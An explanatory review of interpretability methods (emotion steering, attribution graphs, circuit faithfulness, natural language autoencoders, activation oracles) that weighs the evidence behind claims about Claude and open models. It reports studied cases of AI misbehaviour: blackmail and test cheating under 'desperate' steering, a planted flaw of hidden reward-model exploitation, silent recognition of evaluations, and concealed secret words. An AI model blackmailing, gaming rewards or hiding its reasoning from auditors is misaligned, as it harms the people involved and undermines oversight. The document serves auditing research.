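| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Even if each blackmail rate came from only 50 answers, the rise from 22% to 72% would be far too large to be explained by chance. Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to 0.1, and fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength of "calm" increased over the same range.

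Sofroniew and colleagues report curves over a range of steering strengths in both directions, so the effect is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of strength. The curves also show how a single measure can mislead. With the "angry" vector, the blackmail rate peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten, so the lower blackmail rate didn't mean that it behaved better.

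The main blackmail experiments compare emotion vectors with each other, not with random vectors. Steering with either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so disrupting the model doesn't by itself produce blackmail. Disruption might well reduce it, though, and testing random vectors at a range of strengths would help show how much of the reduction under "calm" is specific to that vector. The steered model still wrote coherent code at a strength of 0.05, which is some evidence against serious damage but doesn't replace testing it on ordinary tasks.

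A bigger worry is that the vector might stand for breaking rules under pressure as much as for an emotion, because people in stories about desperation tend to do desperate things. In one of the published examples, a man approaches a woman at her office although he faces arrest if he contacts her again. Stories about desperate people who behave well would help separate the emotion from the rule-breaking.

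The results also don't establish that desperation causes blackmail when nobody is steering the model. Blackmail was more common on versions of the prompt where the "desperate" vector was more active, but that is a correlation. Steering away from "desperate" reduced the rate to zero, but this doesn't prove that blackmail depends on the vector's normal activity, because subtracting a fixed amount can push the activation past neutral in the opposite direction. Setting the activation along that direction to its average would be a cleaner test. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other representations are probably involved.

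The researchers also found no lasting emotional state belonging to Claude. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a fictional character. The researchers say their results do not imply that the model feels anything. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed.

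### Predicting which features will steer

Features with the same label can have different effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features in a Claude model that both fire on the word "green" and directly promote green-related words. When asked for the colour of grass, the model answered "Green". Inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second changed nothing. But when the model was asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed its answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

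What distinguished them was which later features they connected to. To test whether this helps in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with only one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the researchers scored the position of the correct one:

normalised rank = (predicted rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

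A score of zero is perfect, and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes gave 0.446, and adding the connections as well gave 0.355. In a group of four, the drop from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the correct feature from an average position of 2.4 to 2.1. Guessing would give 2.5.

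The researchers chose groups that were hard to tell apart, so the usual descriptions probably do better on ordinary features. They also tested only ten groups, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Still, the same approach worked on a set of "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features made the model blackmail when the researchers steered with it. It was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it.

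## Judging step-by-step explanations of a single answer

Attribution graphs are the best-known attempt to show how a commercial model got from a question to its answer. Steering can show only that a feature affects the answer. Anthropic published the method for building these graphs in March 2025 as *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. A graph supports claims of the form "on this prompt, these steps contributed to this token". How far to trust such a claim depends on how the researchers built the graph.

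### How researchers build the graph

The features in the graph come from a transcoder, a tool that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored in 2024. It predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using more units than the block has neurons, with only a few active at once. This lets researchers trace influence from one feature to the next without going through the neurons in between.

Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder, which covers every layer together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

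strengths at layer m: a_m = JumpReLU(E_m x_m)

predicted MLP output at layer n: ŷ_n = D_(1→n) a_1 + D_(2→n) a_2 + … + D_(n→n) a_n

Here x_m is the residual stream at layer m, and the E and D terms are learned matrices. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Putting these predictions in place of all the MLP outputs gives the replacement model. Anthropic developed the method on an 18-layer research model, and there the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. (These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so they were harder than average.)

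The stand-in disagrees with the original too often to be a good guide to any particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add a fixed quantity, called an error node, to each MLP output to supply whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the stream before each block, at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. This corrected version, the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original. That match isn't evidence that the explanation is right, because the error nodes would produce it with any transcoder, however bad.

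With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

edge weight from s to t = a_s × w_(s→t)

An edge's value is the source feature's strength on this prompt multiplied by its effective weight, which is how much one unit of the source adds to the target's input along all paths through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Suppose a Dallas feature has strength 4 and an effective weight of 0.5 on a Texas feature. The edge between them is then 2. If a feature for the word "state" adds another 1 and an error node adds 0.5, the Texas feature's total input is 3.5. The two features account for 3 of this, and the error node's 0.5 is unexplained.

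Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths, keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of that influence, and then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and 1/500 of the edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. So people group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes" and draw a small diagram of the groups they find most interesting. Anthropic's researchers tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

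### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku could work out that the state is Texas and then find its capital, or it could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both a path through Texas features and direct edges from Dallas features to the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the path by changing features in Haiku itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, a group of features they called "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

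The best test in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" swapped features between two prompts. The paper first recorded which California features were active when Oakland replaced Dallas in the prompt. It then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A general disturbance or a memorised link between Dallas and Austin is very unlikely to explain why Haiku gave the capital of the state whose features had been activated. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

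The swap shows that Haiku can use its representation of a U.S. state to find a capital on this prompt. It doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through the representation of Texas and how much through the shortcut.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In the rhyming example, Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph led back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". Steering the planning features changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break.

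They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. One of the published examples for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents something a little broader than the word.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used two conditions to test for planned rhymes: the model must represent the word before writing it, and the representation must affect what the model writes. The rabbit poem meets both. But Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some planned words. We can't tell which from the 70% figure, because it measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers give it.

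### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. They chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying without a set test, so the figure doesn't show that they understand a quarter of what Haiku does. A company that shows three convincing graphs should therefore say how many prompts it tried.

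Readers can infer too much even from a successful case. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku used one set of features to estimate the size of the sum and another to find its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92 (because 6 + 6 = 12), but the model answered 91. These experiments are good evidence for two separate pathways, but the explanation that the model doubles the remaining digit doesn't fit the second result.

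The addition case also shows why people want such explanations. When someone asked Haiku how it got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school, but the graph contained nothing like this method.

### What the graph leaves out

The biggest gap in these graphs is that they show what information attention heads moved between positions, but not why the heads attended to those positions. For example, Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" because an attention head finds what followed "Aunt" the last time. Haiku's graph for this prompt leaves out that step and only shows "Sally" features connecting to the output "Sally".

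The same problem is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on tokens following "(b)" and did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. *Circuit Tracing* describes the graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one stops there. In one test, a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders tend to do worst on text unlike their training data. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use such text, so the method may well explain least about these attempts, which safety investigators most need to understand.

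The graphs also show only active features by default. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answered, a researcher has to notice that the suppressed features are missing from the graph. Anthropic's team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

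### Experiments that have to agree with the graph

When researchers change a feature to check a graph, the method itself can guarantee part of the result. In Anthropic's experiments, researchers choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. They also keep the attention weights fixed. The later layers then run as usual.

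In the example above, the Dallas feature adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the Texas feature's input. If the researchers set the Dallas feature to −4, it adds −2 instead, so the Texas feature's input falls by 4. This drop is guaranteed when the Texas feature reads from a layer inside the chosen range, because the experiment multiplies the same numbers as the graph. A chart showing that inhibiting the Dallas feature weakened the Texas feature might therefore confirm only the arithmetic.

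The indirect effects are a real test, because a change to the Texas features need not carry through later layers to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output their most important evidence, and the switch to "Sacramento" is one such change. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. However, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal strength, and they usually reported the layer range with the largest effect.

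*Circuit Tracing* also reports that, across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. It then compares the effects of making the same change in the research model and in its local replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are thus better evidence for the broad steps of a short path than for exact effects many layers apart.

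### Scoring a graph

Anthropic uses two scores to measure how much of a graph comes from readable parts rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt.

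A high replacement score is much harder to achieve than a high completeness score. If an answer depends on a chain of three steps and error nodes supply 20% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.80 but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51.

One example graph for the 18-layer research model, built with a cross-layer transcoder, scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement before pruning. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores for the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Longer paths probably explain much of the drop in replacement. On another prompt, paths averaged 3.7 steps with the separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Pruning also lowers the scores. For a prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes and 0.58 for one cut to 27 nodes. None of these figures are for Haiku.

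Shorter paths are easier to read but may be wrong. Suppose a model recognises Copenhagen in layer 1 and uses that in layer 5 to produce Denmark. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this with one feature for each step, or it can let the Copenhagen feature write Denmark straight into the output of layer 5. The second option needs only one active feature, so the penalty on active features favours it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows transcoders skipping steps in this way in a toy model whose true steps are known, and gives preliminary evidence that this also happens in real language models.

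A high replacement score could therefore come partly from the transcoder skipping steps. The direct edges from Dallas to Austin might be a real shortcut in Haiku or a longer chain that the transcoder has collapsed. Redrawing the graph with a separate transcoder for each layer would help distinguish the two.

### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Other researchers try to explain how a model performs a whole task instead of how it answers a single prompt. They look for the circuit responsible for the task and usually judge it by criteria like those in Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small.

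Faithfulness asks whether the circuit alone behaves like the whole model. A common formula is:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

F is a measure of performance, such as the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If F is 4.0 for M, 3.6 for C and 0 for ∅, the circuit is 90% faithful. A simpler alternative is circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

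A circuit is complete if removing any set K of its components from both the circuit and the model leaves them performing similarly, so that F(C without K) is close to F(M without K). This differs from Anthropic's completeness score. A circuit is minimal if every component is needed. For each component v, there should be some set K for which removing v along with K clearly changes the circuit's performance compared with removing K alone.

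A circuit can pass two of these tests and fail the third. In GPT-2 small, for example, a circuit that left out the backup heads could be faithful and minimal but incomplete. Anyone who relied on it would wrongly expect the behaviour to stop if the name movers were switched off.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. If they replace activations with averages over similar sentences, the averages still contain the information those sentences share, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. If they use zeros, the same circuit may score much lower. According to *Circuit Tracing*, Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that existing faithfulness measures were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant ablation choices. A faithfulness percentage means little unless the researchers also state the ablation method.

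### More than one right answer

More than one circuit can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which means answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations, which used different logic gates to explain what the neurons do.

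They also worked in the reverse order, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching the network for parts that behaved like the steps of each. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different placements in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks, up to about four, reduced the number. Commercial models are very large but also perform very many tasks, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but say that anyone who believes it doesn't should show why.

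Someone who only wants to predict or control a behaviour may not mind having several explanations that work equally well. Having several matters more when a company uses one of them to make claims about new situations, because two circuits that match on every tested input can differ on an untested one.

### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

In practice, researchers search for circuits with fast approximations of patching, and the results can be unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by resampling the original examples, searched for a circuit with each, and compared the results:

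overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The average overlap was 0.561, which means two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, with freshly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

Changing the settings could have a far larger effect. When Llama had to name a later year than the one in the prompt, two reasonable configurations of the same method produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs, so their error rates were no help in choosing between them. On the task of choosing the right name, two circuits shared just one connection. That result is less worrying because both gave a different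 answer from the full model on 69% of inputs, so neither explained the model well.

Some of this instability comes from the approximations. When the researchers measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, it still varied across inputs by about half its average. With the approximation, the variation was often larger than the average. Better methods could remove the extra noise, but not the variation in the model. The circuits may also share a stable core and differ mostly in unimportant connections, which this measure of overlap can't show.

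The way people compare circuits can create agreement too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two seemed to use largely the same attention heads, but their overlap in groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The agreement on heads also fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. For example, if 100 heads tie for ten places in both models, taking them in numerical order gives the same ten each time, while choosing at random gives an overlap of one head on average.

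Researchers disagree about how much structural differences between circuits matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally distinct circuits can implement the same computation, which would make their differences mostly superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) treats this possibility as the strongest objection to its own finding that circuit-level claims change under defensible choices of analysis. It tested whether its circuits were interchangeable and found that they weren't. Both papers could be right about the circuits they studied, so a team that dismisses a difference as superficial needs to run this test.

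The task itself can also make circuits unstable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of one task may share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. Standard methods can merge several mechanisms into one circuit that describes none of them well. The proposed remedy is to group examples that the model processes in similar ways and find a circuit for each group.

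An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it avoids the problem of averaging over a dataset. The equivalent checks are to paraphrase the prompt and to train another transcoder. If the Texas step still appears in both checks, the claim that Haiku used it becomes much stronger, even if the individual features change.

### Benchmarks and replications

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on four tasks and five models. One part tests how well methods find circuits, and scores them at a range of circuit sizes because any method can reach high faithfulness by including nearly the whole model. Methods that estimate each component's effect, or that learn which components to keep, did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable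 effects also helped in a competition based on the benchmark.

The other part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model represents a particular variable in a task. A method that learns from labelled examples did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues see the differences between methods as a sign of real progress.

After finding a circuit, someone still has to explain what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested AI agents on this task using 84 small circuits with known answers. The best agent chose the correct role from five options for 79% of components, but no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1 for its written descriptions. On an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, the best agent explained eight of ten components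 correctly.

Several groups have rebuilt the attribution graph method for open-weight models. Neuronpedia describes a public library that covers Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 that also processes images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. These projects show that other people can use the method, but they can't confirm the findings about Haiku, whose parameters Anthropic has not released.

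## Judging tools that translate activations into text

Attribution graphs still need people to label and group features. Activation-to-text tools skip both steps by having a language model describe an activation in ordinary sentences. The output reads like a report of the model's thoughts. Šekrst and Geld point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that Anthropic described its own tool that way when announcing it. People can read these descriptions without training, which makes it easy to believe them too quickly.

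### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published Anthropic's tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. It pairs two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token's starting numbers. It writes four or five short snippets of text. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those snippets and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the attempt:

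reconstruction error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h from z. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with a small reconstruction error more likely.

When the researchers started from plain copies, the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So they first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and list what a language model would probably use to predict the next token. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage alone explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60–80%. About half of the final score therefore came from imitating Claude's guesses about what matters in a text.

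Each NLA reads one layer at one position and writes about 500 tokens per activation. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts.

### Why a false description can score well

The reconstruction error measures only how far the reconstructed activation is from the original, so a false description can score well. Suppose an activation is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number represents Korean history and the second represents the style of an official chronicle. From the true description "a text about Korean history", the reconstructor produces (1, 0), with an error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. The false description "a quotation from a Korean royal chronicle" conveys both the topic and the style, so the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6), with no error, and training would favour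 this description. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake when it described a text about Korean historical records as referring to a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, a postcode identifies a street without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the reconstruction score also ignores the activation's length. A description can therefore omit anything the length conveys without lowering the score.

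The two models could in theory develop a private code in which ordinary words stand for something else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the plain meaning of the words. Deleting true claims also worsened the reconstructions more than deleting false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking any single claim.

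Longer training doesn't reliably improve an NLA's descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Every test score improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. By round 500, the descriptions had become worse at naming the technique behind a mathematical answer and the period in which a book was written, even though reconstruction of the activations was still improving.

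Bazzani and Mossing then added a short final training stage in which another model judged the tool's claims, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. But the judge can only check claims against the text, so this stage doesn't directly train the tool to describe the reasoning of the model being interpreted accurately.

### What the tests on three Claude models measured

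Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested the NLAs in five settings where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. Scores rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86% on one classification task.

The Opus NLA did best on four of the five tests despite explaining less variance than the other two NLAs. Variance explained is therefore a poor way to rank NLAs for different models. The researchers also say that a language model that had read the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores don't show that the activations were necessary.

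A substantial share of the NLAs' claims about the text were false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. For Opus, the descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about names or quotations, so the researchers read them for themes. That is sensible for claims about the text, but checking descriptions against the text can't measure the error rate for claims about what the model believes or intends.

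### Checking the findings about Claude Opus 4.6

During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. This is the best check in the study, because the training data exists independently of the NLA. Retraining without the faulty data would test whether it caused the behaviour.

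In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

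A third check used the NLA to change the model's behaviour. The system prompt contained a formula rewarding even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, Opus nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at one token. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence about a belief the model held before choosing. Šekrst and Geld reply that editing a representation of the task instructions would have the same effect. The test is also better evidence about the edited description than about the original, since adding a "penalised" vector might work even if the NLA had misread the original activations.

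The descriptions may have been right, but they may not have been needed to find the explanations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) examined four of the published NLA case studies, including the language switching and the calculator. In each, Claude Opus could guess the explanation from an account of the behaviour alone. A guess isn't evidence, but a company that credits a discovery to its tool should report what a model suggests without the tool.

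The most important finding for safety is about tests that Opus recognised without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and flagged the transcript if the tool's description of any of them referred to being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Opus never mentioned a test in its own words.

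For comparison, the researchers flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations (4%), both about designing evaluations. With only 50 conversations, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence that it differs from ordinary conversations. The percentages also rise with the number of tokens the researchers sample from each transcript. If 0.08% of descriptions mentioned a test by chance, sampling 50 tokens would flag 4% of transcripts and sampling 500 would flag 33%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the figures only to compare conditions.

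The comparisons came out as predicted. Steering Opus towards awareness of being tested raised the rate, steering away from it lowered the rate, and rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial wording or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern. The results are good evidence that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that this something is a belief.

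The NLA also missed suspicion that Opus had put in writing. On the blackmail test, Opus wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected suspicion. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention suspicion. The absence of suspicion in an NLA's descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

### Finding a planted flaw

The auditing benchmark used a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted flaw. Researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover that Haiku was knowingly exploiting the biases.

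Agents that could talk to the model and use an NLA found this without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent asked the model for a recipe and found NLA descriptions that linked the chocolate in it to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well without the NLA, and adding it didn't improve their results.

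Three details limit the result. The NLA read a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, while NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. Someone auditing a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours tools that supply it. And they built the NLA from the planted-flaw model, so the verbaliser had also learned about the Oxford study. Giving the same verbaliser activations from ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show how much of its output came from the activations.

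### Oracles, lenses and generated examples

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one on a model trained to play a game in which it hints at the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word. Users can ask an oracle about one specific thing, but their question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the questions changed the scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. A report that relies on an oracle should give the exact question and the results for other wordings.

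The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later layer changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many text positions, multiplies the activation by the average and converts the result into token scores as the model does at its last layer. Because the table is fixed, the output can't be a made-up story, but the average can fit a particular context badly. Neel Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, in a commentary on the paper that Anthropic published.

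In October 2026, Anthropic described a revision called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group, and combines the tables using learned weights that mostly discard the groups giving poor readings. It also filters out spurious tokens. Anthropic reports that the new lens finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but presents the work as preliminary. Because the filter changes which tokens a reader sees, a claim based on this lens should include the unfiltered list.

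*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, November 2026) describes a tool that receives a direction and writes example texts meant to activate it. Anyone with the model's parameters can check a text without relying on another model's judgement, by running it through the model and measuring how closely the resulting activations line up with the direction (the cosine between them).

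Three tests compared several tools on Qwen3.6-27B, another open-weight model. In the first, a judge chose the concept behind a steering vector from ten options. The other two measured how often the output contained a word that the prompt only implied.

| Tool | Concept behind a steering vector | Unstated theme of a passage | Unstated step in a factual question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example generator | 95.8% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
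| NLA | 92.8% | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| Jacobian lens, one layer | 85.3% | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| Search of existing text | 61.4% | 8.8% | 31.5% |

The NLA wrote about four times as much text as the example generator, which gave it more chances to include the right word.

A text that passes the check activates the direction, but it may represent only part of what the direction responds to. When another model wrote feature descriptions from the generated examples, the descriptions matched 38% of the other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real text. The generator also named a topic more often when the prompt mentioned it (57.1%) than when the prompt told the model to focus on it (23.8%), so its output may reflect what stands out in the prompt rather than what the model is focusing on.

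### Is the tool reading the activation or the prompt?

Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them. A tool could reconstruct the prompt from an activation and then answer a question from general knowledge, without revealing anything else about the model. The simplest control is to give the same prompt and question to a language model that has no access to the activations.

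In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ran this control on a forerunner of activation oracles. On factual questions used in earlier research, the tool and the prompt-only model both averaged 64% with a Llama model. With a Mistral model, the tool scored 61% and the prompt-only model 68%.

The control should use the strongest model available to read the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen did better with NLA descriptions than with the texts themselves under almost every wording of the question, which suggests that the NLA revealed information the model couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions had far less to add.

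A harder test is to train the model under study on facts the tool has never seen. Li and colleagues did this with invented people and invented attributes, such as a favourite food, and the tool got none of them right. They also ran the reverse test, training the tool on the facts but not the model under study. A faithful tool would have scored zero, but this one named the right favourite food 45% of the time, so its answers came from its own training. These experiments used older tools and models with 8 billion parameters, so they don't establish that NLAs fail in the same way.

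NLAs have since passed a test of this kind. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to twelve models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs came from the original models, which had no secret word, and the prompts were identical for all three words. The descriptions still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, which neither the prompt nor the verbaliser's own knowledge can explain.

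### Repeating the reading and predicting behaviour

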